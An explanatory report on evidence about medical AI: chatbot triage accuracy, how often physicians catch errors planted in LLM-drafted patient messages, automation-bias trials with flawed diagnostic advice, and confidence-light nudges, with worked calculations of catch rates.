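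The figure for free answers is high partly because it is hard to turn prose into a letter. Every free answer that counted as under-triage was placed in the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The typical advice to the ketoacidosis patient who gave no test results was to check his glucose and ketones at once, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. Of all the free answers, 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't yet have.

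Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so their study doesn't show that it is safe. They don't claim that the models are safe either. An earlier version of their paper argued that natural wording makes triage accurate again, but they have since withdrawn that as a general claim. They acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They do show that the 52% can't be taken as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies.

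Conditional advice is better than telling someone with ketoacidosis to wait two days, but it leaves the last decision to the patient, who has to take a reading, compare it with a threshold and act on the result. Some patients would probably get this wrong, since the Oxford participants often left correct suggestions from the chat out of their answers.

Physicians didn't always agree on what counted as an error. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to re-examine 15 contested answers, and the physician's preferred level of care fell within Mount Sinai's accepted range in only six. This physician also doubted that the asthma patient who gave only symptoms needed to go to the emergency department. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, but if careful physicians disagree this much about hard cases, the errors that remain after a chatbot is reviewed will depend partly on who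 reviews it.

### Objections from OpenAI and others

OpenAI has objected that the models in the Oxford trial are now retired and that tests like these don't reflect how people really use its products. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI's usual disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment also covers ChatGPT Health. The disclaimer is a weak reply to a test of triage, because OpenAI launched the tool partly to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", as the Mount Sinai team note.

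The complaint about unrealistic use is a fair criticism of the Mount Sinai test, which allowed no questions and required a letter as the answer. It is a weaker criticism of the Oxford trial, where participants could write whatever they liked for as long as they liked.

Ethan Goh, who led a randomised trial of physicians using GPT-4, cautions that the scenarios were invented, a limitation of both studies. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Someone who really has the worst headache of his life is more motivated than a volunteer earning £2.25, and can answer questions that a script doesn't cover. But he may also be frightened, confused or in too much pain to type. The Mount Sinai team argue that their error rates are a lower bound, because real patients leave out details that their tidy vignettes included. But real patients can also answer follow-up questions, which the vignettes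 didn't allow, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

### Whether laypeople can spot bad advice

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) suggests that patients often can't recognise a chatbot's mistakes, and so need more protection from them. The researchers had an LLM answer 150 questions that physicians had answered on HealthTap, a website where the public can ask them questions. Four physicians graded the LLM's answers and found 44% low in accuracy. In three experiments, each with about 100 people, laypeople then judged a mixture of physicians' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers.

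Participants could tell who had written an answer about half the time, no better than chance. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the physicians' answers, and said they were likely to follow them. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the physicians' answers were often hasty and hard to read. The AI answers grouped as inaccurate also included some that the graders thought doubtful rather than plainly wrong. Participants were rating answers to other people's questions, so they didn't have to act on the advice.

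*But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to chatbot advice about symptoms, is more encouraging. Its participants often recognised inaccurate advice, though not always, and trusted it less. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants wanted a second opinion. The two studies used different questions and wrong answers, and some errors are surely easier to spot than others. Neither study gives a rate of error detection that patients should rely on in an emergency.

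Shekar and colleagues also found that laypeople trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. A physician's name on a message may therefore make a patient less likely to question it. That extra trust is deserved if the physician has checked the message properly, but if she approved it without reading it, the patient is less cautious about a message that she hasn't checked.

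### What newer models change

The Oxford trial tested old models, and the researchers expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests. But the old models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could add only about five percentage points on that measure. To close the gap, newer chatbots would have to get more information from users and give answers that are easier to act on.

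Of the free answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected from chatbots, 37% contained at least one direct question to the patient. The share ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers stopped each exchange there, so the study doesn't show what the models would have done with the replies. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage by chatbots, also criticizes single-message tests because they can't show whether a system changes its advice when the patient adds a symptom.

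A newer model isn't always better at triage, even when it works alone. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) compared older and newer chatbots from four developers. From the older to the newer version, the share of psychiatric emergencies recognised rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4.2 for Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5 and fell by 3.6 for Gemini Pro.

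In a Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used a chatbot that followed a structured workflow, and others used a minimally prompted one built on the same LLM. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the structured version higher and judged both to be medically safe. Better design can evidently improve these conversations. But everyone used a chatbot, and the trial's main results concern preparation for a visit, not whether people recognised that they needed one. The trial therefore can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues measured in 2024 has narrowed.

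The clinicians' ratings in Google's trial also did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings. A company that monitors its chatbot through user satisfaction could therefore miss medical problems that a clinician would see. Reading only the transcripts, however, a clinician could fail to notice that the patient was no better prepared afterward.

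## Physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Many clinics let patients write to their doctor through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the medical record. Patients ask about symptoms, test results, refills and appointments. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the number of messages patients wrote rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, sees around 15 patients a day and gets roughly 500 messages a week, which can keep him working until 9:30 p.m. (Connecticut Public, *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, 2026).

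LLMs now draft some of these replies. Software in the record system gives the model the patient's message and parts of the chart, and the model writes an answer for the physician to edit and send. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes the system at NYU Langone Health, where clinicians can start from the draft or write their own reply, and the patient receives nothing until the clinician sends it.

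Checking AI-drafted replies is a form of review before release, and in principle it protects patients well. The physician can see the patient's message, his medical history and the draft, and she can change anything before the reply is sent. In practice, how well this protects patients depends on how many of the model's mistakes she notices.

### Four planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, edited the drafts as she saw fit and "sent" them. Four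 of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors, and its descriptions suggest what a reviewer needed in order to notice each one.

| Error in the draft | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt name of a medicine | The draft alone, unless the misspelling is another drug's name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | The draft alone, if the physician knows the current guidance |
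| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's message, read against the draft |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | The patient's message, read against the draft |

None of the four clearly required the chart. It could have helped with some, for instance by showing which medicine the patient takes or whether the child had already been diagnosed with diabetes. But the child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, and a physician who knew them could have objected to a generic reply about stomach viruses without looking anything up.

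Twenty physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, including four drafts with errors. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one.

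Five to seven of the 20 physicians caught each error, a rate of 25% to 35%. With so few physicians, these figures are imprecise. Five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%.

Physicians can also edit a draft without correcting its error. At least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, so at least four changed something and left the error in. A clinic that counts edits to check whether its doctors are reading the drafts would have recorded those four as careful reviewers.

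Afterwards, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. Only one physician sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent an unsafe or inaccurate one. Doctors can't report errors they didn't notice, so asking them whether the tool works well won't reveal the problem.

### How many unsafe drafts get through

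To turn a catch rate into a number of patients, a clinic also needs to know how often the drafts are unsafe. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) provides an early estimate from a study carried out in Boston in 2023. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists rated the drafts, and in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited. In one rating the risk was death. The usual fault was a failure to recognise or convey how urgent the situation was.

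Suppose a clinic's model produces 1,000 drafts and 7% of them are unsafe:

unsafe drafts = 1,000 × 0.07 = 70

caught at a 30% catch rate = 70 × 0.30 = 21

sent to patients = 70 − 21 = 49

Across the range that Biro and colleagues measured, physicians would send about 46 to 53 unsafe replies. This estimate doesn't include any harm the physicians add. Under the formula for residual error, their review would make more drafts unsafe than it fixed if they spoiled more than 21 of the 930 safe drafts.

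The 7% figure dates from 2023 and covers only the worst drafts. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the study took place, reports that the oncologists judged 82.1% of the drafts safe, which leaves almost 18% they had at least some doubt about. But cancer patients are sicker than most people who write to a family doctor, and models have improved since 2023.

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 radiation oncology messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point quality scale, drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, averaged 2.95, while those from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing. Better drafts are probably safer, but the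 study did not establish how safe these drafts were, so it provides no current figure to replace the 7%.

Clinics also don't send every draft. At NYU Langone, clinicians used the drafts around 20% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024. If they had chosen drafts without regard to quality, 1,000 drafts would have led to 200 replies. Of these, 14 would have started as unsafe drafts, and about 10 would still have been unsafe when sent. Clinicians presumably reject drafts that look bad, which lowers the number further, but this does little to stop unsafe drafts that read well, such as one about stomach viruses.

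### From a simulation to a real inbox

In the experiment, 22% of the drafts contained an error, about three times the rate in the example above. Physicians who see errors that often have more reason to stay alert than those who see an error in one of every hundred drafts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that reliable AI can make clinicians less vigilant. Biro and colleagues thought this might have happened even during their short test, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no errors. If they are right, physicians might do worse over months of using a reliable system.

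The physicians also knew they were in a study, which tends to make people more careful. But no real patient could come to harm, which may have made them less careful. A doctor answering her own messages often knows the patient. She may remember that a child has been losing weight, or notice that a man who rarely complains is complaining now. But she is also answering between appointments or late in the evening. Some of these differences would make physicians check drafts better in the study than in practice, and others would make them check worse. A simulation can't show which effect is larger.

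It does show that practising physicians can miss dangerous errors even when the patient's message is on the screen and reviewing drafts is their only task, so a physician's approval doesn't establish that a draft is safe. The 30% in the example suggests the problem may be large, but it doesn't tell us how often physicians at a particular clinic would catch such errors, and it isn't an estimate for real inboxes.

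Evidence on AI-drafted clinical notes gives some grounds for optimism. *For the record*, a review of software that writes such notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of about 88%. A clinician checking such a note can compare it with what she remembers saying, and a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The errors involving the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were both omissions, so the text of those drafts may have contained nothing to correct.

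### Why careful review may not save time

The Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) shows how often drafts leave out what a clinician would have said. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians and used 144,000 of them to train models. Their tests were much smaller, with two sets of 300 messages and one of 100. They presented the results at a computational linguistics conference in July.

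No clinician edited any drafts in these tests. The researchers instead took a reply that a clinician had written to each message and had a specially trained model compare it with the LLM's draft, sentence by sentence. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of her own reply that the draft already covers. The researchers combined the two in one score:

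edit score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They interpreted a score of 0.25 as a 25% reduction in editing. The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt explaining what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26. On average, its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician who wanted the reply she would have written herself would have had to delete four fifths of the draft and add more than half of her message.

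The low score doesn't mean that most of the draft was wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians evidently differ widely in what they would tell the same patient, and a reply can be safe without matching what a particular doctor would write.

The models' lack of questions is more worrying. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special training or prompting did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about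 whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked only whether the diet advice was reasonable could easily have approved it.

Burdick, one of the researchers, says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He says a physician who has to edit 75% of a draft may spend more time and energy than if she had written the reply from scratch. He guesses that she needs to change less than 30% for the benefit to be substantial. By the team's measure, even the best drafts were far from that threshold, although the team has not yet measured how long physicians spend editing.

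Studies in working clinics have found mixed results. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports on a study at Columbia University's medical centre, where patients got replies 29.5% faster when clinicians used the tool. But overall response times rose 8.6% after the centre introduced it, and clinicians did no less work after hours. Clinicians may use drafts mainly for messages that are easy to answer, in which case the 29.5% overstates the tool's effect. At NYU Langone, response times fell by 7%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, finds that time savings were inconsistent and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts.

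Response time measures how long the patient waits, so it is a poor measure of the effort of reviewing. Researchers quoted elsewhere by TechTarget estimate that reading both the patient's message and a draft reply takes about 135% longer than reading the message alone. For a message that takes 30 seconds to read, the draft would add about 40 seconds. Much of the editing also has little to do with safety. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so common.

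Reviewing a draft thoroughly takes most of the work of writing a reply. The physician has to read the message, check the chart and decide what she would tell the patient, because otherwise she has nothing to compare the draft with. She also has to read the draft, and the only work she is sure to avoid is some of the typing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician takes 30 seconds to read a patient's message, 60 to check the chart and decide what to say, and 60 to type a short reply, for a total of 150 seconds. If she reviews an AI draft carefully, she still reads the message and checks the chart, then spends 40 seconds reading the draft and 30 correcting it, for a total of 160. If she only reads the message, skims the draft for 15 seconds and presses send, she spends 45. Over 500 messages, writing takes nearly 21 hours, full review about 22, and skimming just over six.

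An AI drafting tool can save a physician time, but almost all of that saving comes from skipping the part of the review that protects patients. She saves the time immediately, while a missed error may come to light weeks later, in another doctor's clinic, or never. Under these conditions, reviews can become superficial even if no one is lazy. A thorough review becomes harder still if the clinic fills the saved time with more appointments.

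The Boston oncologists may have taken a similar shortcut. Before seeing any drafts, they answered the patients' questions themselves, in 34 words on average. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words, and the oncologists' edited versions averaged 160. The edited versions were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. Some of the extra text was useful education that a busy doctor would have left out. But the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to include advice to come in for an examination, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the physicians might be adopting the model's assessment rather than using the model to express their own.

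The oncologists did not know whether a person or GPT-4 had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they thought a human had written GPT-4's text. So trust in AI can't fully explain why they relied on the drafts. Reading a plausible draft, whoever wrote it, seems to make it harder to think of a different answer.

### The case against relying on vigilance

In a 2024 *JAMA* commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that people are prone to err and that their vigilance is an unreliable way to make AI safe. Wachter, a physician, also defends chatbots as often better than patients' alternatives. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be worth having even if the people checking it miss many of its mistakes.

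Review could weaken without doctors being careless or anyone deciding that it should. As the model improves and reviewers' attention fades, hospitals may also become more confident in the tool and give each doctor more drafts to check. BMJ Future Health (2026) adds that regulators in the US and Europe and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, which gives oversight to people already at the limits of their time and attention.

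Even a weak safeguard can prevent harm. In the example of 1,000 drafts, physicians with a 30% catch rate stop 21 unsafe messages, and some of those patients might otherwise have stayed at home with a blood clot. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* reports that nearly all of 40 patients interviewed insisted that a clinician review AI drafts before sending them. These are good reasons to keep the physician in the process, but they don't justify counting on her to catch nearly everything or skipping other precautions because she is there. Most of the patients also wanted to be told when AI had written a message, which California doesn't require if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it.

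Adler-Milstein and colleagues propose design strategies to make vigilance more effective. The researchers who interviewed the patients recommend record systems that prevent clinicians from sending a message they haven't reviewed. Such a system can check that a doctor opened a draft, or make her tick a box, but it can't check that she thought about the draft. It would probably have changed little in Biro and colleagues' experiment, where reviewing was all the physicians had to do.

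A clinic could go further and hide the draft until the physician has recorded how soon the patient needs care. She would then judge the urgency before the draft could influence her, and the software could flag a draft that conflicts with her judgment. If she marks the child with ketoacidosis as an emergency, a draft about stomach viruses would stand out. This step targets the kind of error that the Boston oncologists considered most dangerous. However, it takes a few seconds per message, which reduces the time savings the clinic bought the tool for, and it fails when the physician herself misjudges the urgency.

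### How a clinic can measure its own catch rate

A clinic can measure how vigilant its doctors are by planting errors in drafts, intercepting the replies before they reach patients, and counting how many errors the doctors fixed. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

The clinic should tell its doctors that it will test them with faulty drafts, but not when. A clinician outside the group being tested writes the drafts, preferably by copying mistakes the model has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot. The drafts should include omissions as well as wrong statements. The software places each draft in a doctor's inbox among her ordinary messages. When she presses send, it holds the reply and passes it to someone who checks whether the error is gone.

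Dangerous errors should be planted only in replies to fictitious patients whose accounts can't receive messages. These patients need believable charts, or the doctors will recognise them as fake. Using real patients' messages would make the test more realistic, but it would delay their answers, and if the software failed to intercept a reply, a patient could receive harmful advice.

The checker should score a reply only on whether it is safe after the doctor's review. A doctor who fixes the grammar but leaves the wrong dose has missed the error. Discarding the draft and writing a safe reply counts as catching it. If the draft left out a warning or question, the final reply must include it.

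Suppose the doctors catch 40 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate, p, is 80%, but 50 tests leave considerable uncertainty. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion is Wilson's formula, in which n is the number of tests and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If doctors catch 40 of 50 planted errors (p = 0.8, n = 50), the formula gives an interval of about 67% to 89%. If 70 in every 1,000 drafts are unsafe, a clinic with this result should expect to send about 14 of them, but the true figure could plausibly be from 8 to 23. Catching 160 of 200 planted errors would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%. The formula assumes that every test is independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger when a few doctors contribute many of the results.

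Frequent tests measure the catch rate sooner but also raise it, because doctors who keep finding planted errors will read more carefully than usual. If ten doctors each handle 500 drafts a week, planting one error per doctor per week gives 50 tests in five weeks and is rare enough to leave their habits mostly unchanged. A clinic that wants its doctors to read more carefully might continue the tests at a higher rate, as long as it doesn't assume the doctors would catch as many errors without them.

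A total of 40 out of 50 can also hide a low catch rate for the most dangerous errors. Suppose 20 of the planted errors failed to send a patient for urgent care, and the doctors caught 12 of those and 28 of the other 30. They would have caught 93% of the lesser errors but only 60% of the dangerous ones, with an interval of about 39% to 78% for the dangerous ones. The clinic could then turn off drafts for messages about new symptoms and keep them for refills and appointments, the kind of routine request for which the Columbia researchers thought the tool most useful.

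## Trials in Pakistan of physicians given wrong AI advice

Researchers can also measure how much wrong advice harms physicians' own diagnoses by giving one group advice with planted errors and another group sound advice on the same cases. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and described it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

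All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers offered 22 physicians the model's original recommendations and the other 22 a version with errors planted in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group chose to consult the AI.

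The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. In an invented example, a man has sudden chest pain that spreads to his back, and his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. The AI lists a heart attack as the most likely diagnosis and suggests blood thinners. The physician has enough information to object, because the difference between the arms suggests a tear in the aorta, in which case blood thinners could kill him. But a heart attack explains the chest pain well, so she has to notice that it doesn't explain the difference in blood pressure.

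*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes the trial's scoring plan. For each case, a physician named three possible diagnoses and got a point for each plausible one. She got one or two points for findings that supported a diagnosis, and the same for findings against it. Her top choice earned one point if it was reasonable and two if it was the best answer, and her proposed next steps earned points similarly. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice she had seen.

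| Outcome | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

Before adjustment, the differences were 11.6 and 14.4 points.

### What one planted error cost

The 14-point drop is an average over six cases, and only three of them contained an error. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the whole drop came from the flawed half:

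(3 × 0 + 3 × drop on flawed cases) / 6 = 14

drop on flawed cases = 28

The 28-point estimate is inferred from the averages, and the researchers did not report it. Its confidence interval runs from about 17 to 39 points, and the unadjusted scores give 23. The estimate also assumes that errors in some cases did not affect how physicians handled the others, which could be wrong. Physicians who spotted an error may have started to distrust good advice, in which case some of the drop came from the cases without errors, and the errors themselves lowered scores by less than 28 points. If spotting an error instead made physicians more careful on every case, the errors lowered scores by more than 28 points.

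The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many patients would have been misdiagnosed. Physicians with sound advice got the top diagnosis right about 90% of the time. If they did equally well on both halves of the test, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors and wrong in 38%. Some of those who were right may never have opened the advice, so physicians who read the errors probably caught fewer than 62% of them.

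Even so, these physicians seem to have done better than the Baltimore-Washington doctors, who missed most of the errors planted in draft messages. They had 12 minutes per case and had just taken a course on evaluating AI output. They also had to make a diagnosis, which forced them to think about the patient, whereas a doctor can send a drafted message without doing so. But the two studies used different errors, and nobody has tested whether the different tasks explain the different results.

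Half of the recommendations offered to the flawed-advice group contained an error, so these physicians, like the doctors in the message experiment, had more reason to stay alert than they would in routine use.

### Why the trial can't show net harm

Every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, some of it flawed. The comparison measures how susceptible they were to errors in the advice. To find out whether an AI that is sometimes wrong does more harm than good, researchers would also need a group working without it.

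An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared physicians who used GPT-4o and conventional resources with physicians who used conventional resources alone. Fifty-eight physicians completed it. The GPT-4o group scored 71.4% and the other group 42.6%, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about the same time on each case.

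The two trials can't be combined to show that physicians given flawed AI advice do about as well as they would without AI. Sound advice added about 27 points and a planted error took away about 28, so the effects are similar in size. But physicians with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 84.9% in one trial and 71.4% in the other, so the cases or the marking must have differed. An average could also hide patients whom a physician would have diagnosed correctly without seeing the AI's answer.

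Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were much less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI. Sánchez reports a British study of ten breast-screening readers. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 39% with the AI and 71% without it.

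A physician who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens by having an AI listen to 260 consultations between Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions every time but displayed them in only some of the consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it gave the matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms had misled both them and the AI.

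The difference of 17 points is a better estimate of the display's effect than the full 55.8%, but it could be due to chance, since only 13 doctors took part and the result was not statistically significant. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The company that makes the system helped run the study, and the doctors in the comparison group were not allowed to look anything up, which probably made the AI seem more useful than it would be in a clinic.

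The Pakistani trial also can't show whether AI training protects physicians. Sánchez points out that everyone had taken the 20-hour course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Even if the course prevented many errors, it didn't prevent enough for a hospital to rely on training alone.

### A traffic light for AI advice

A later trial by the LUMS team tested whether changing what physicians saw on the screen could make them more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups saw errors in three of the six recommendations. One group also saw a nudge, a design feature that steers people's behaviour without restricting their choices.

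The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, a number and a coloured light rated the recommendation for the current case, based on the average of three LLMs' confidence scores for it. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry of the same title lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the planned raters, so one of the three was to be the model that had written the advice.

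| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

The light helps a physician decide where to spend her limited time. In the invented chest pain case, two of the raters might report low confidence in a heart attack because of the difference in blood pressure. The light would turn red, and she would go back to the vignette. She would have to work out what was wrong herself, because the light only indicates that the advice is doubtful.

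Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those without it (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. A planted error appeared to lower scores by 28 points in the 2025 trial, so the nudge would have recovered roughly half of that loss. However, the two trials used different models, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include almost no benefit or a nearly complete recovery. Part of the gain may also have come from the clean cases, if the nudge reassured physicians about correct advice.

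A difference in average scores can't show how many errors the physicians still followed. The trial also doesn't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts. The accuracy figure may have had little effect, and it was a poor guide in the trial because half the recommendations contained an error, far more than a current model's test scores would suggest. In a clinic, a physician might even read "95% accurate" as permission to stop checking.

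### When the rating models share an error

The light helps the physician catch an error only if the rating models detect it. If all three rate a wrong diagnosis as plausible, the light is orange or green, and the physician has less reason to check than she would with no light.

Suppose that a share s of the AI's errors get a red light, and that physicians catch errors at one rate under a red light and at a lower rate otherwise. The overall catch rate is:

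c = s × c(red) + (1 − s) × c(not red)

In an invented example, physicians catch 40% of errors without the light. With it, they catch 70% of errors marked red but only 25% of the rest, because the other colours reassure them. If the raters mark 80% of errors red, physicians catch 61% overall. If the raters mark only 20% red, physicians catch 34%, fewer than without the light. With these numbers, the light helps only if the raters mark more than a third of errors red.

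The trial probably made flagging easier than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations that it would not have written. When the model makes its own mistake, whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis can also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly. The other two models come from different companies and may be better at flagging such mistakes. But models learn from much of the same medical text, and any fact missing from the patient's record is unavailable to all of them.

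Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If the light turns red below 85% and the three models' ratings are 95%, 95% and 75%, the average is 88% and the light is orange, even though one rating is well below the threshold. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid missing dangerous errors could use the lowest rating instead. That would turn more lights red, including some on sound advice, and physicians who keep finding nothing wrong may start to ignore red lights.

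The colour scheme also assumes that answers the raters are 90% sure of are right about 90% of the time, because it compares a model's confidence in one answer with the share of test questions that ChatGPT gets right. A developer would have to check this assumption on real cases before choosing the thresholds.

### Experienced physicians

In a German experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

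| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's ratings were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got most cases wrong. The AI was fictitious, its error rate was far higher than a real product's, and no patient depended on the answers, so the drops in performance may not be the same size in a hospital. But the results show that a study in which the AI is nearly always right could make junior and senior reviewers look equally safe.

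*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than others. This matters for staffing because a department might give routine work like checking AI output to its junior doctors.

A general suspicion of computers may not help physicians much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. The difficulty seems to be judging advice without knowing the answer, and experienced physicians have an advantage because they know the answer more often.

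### Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer

A physician who has already written down her own diagnosis can compare it with the AI's answer. If the two differ, she knows that at least one is wrong. The previous section suggested a small version of this for patient messages, where she records the urgency before seeing the draft. Sánchez also recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses first, though in a conceptual framework that no trial has tested.

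The evidence on overall accuracy doesn't favour having clinicians give their opinion before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a version of GPT customised for collaboration with clinicians. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, and others saw it after giving their own. The system displayed a synthesis of both views with critiques. Compared with clinicians who used conventional resources, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

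Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite older research on decision support that supports the same conclusion. In that research, suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. People who have committed to an answer tend to keep it, even when given good advice against it.

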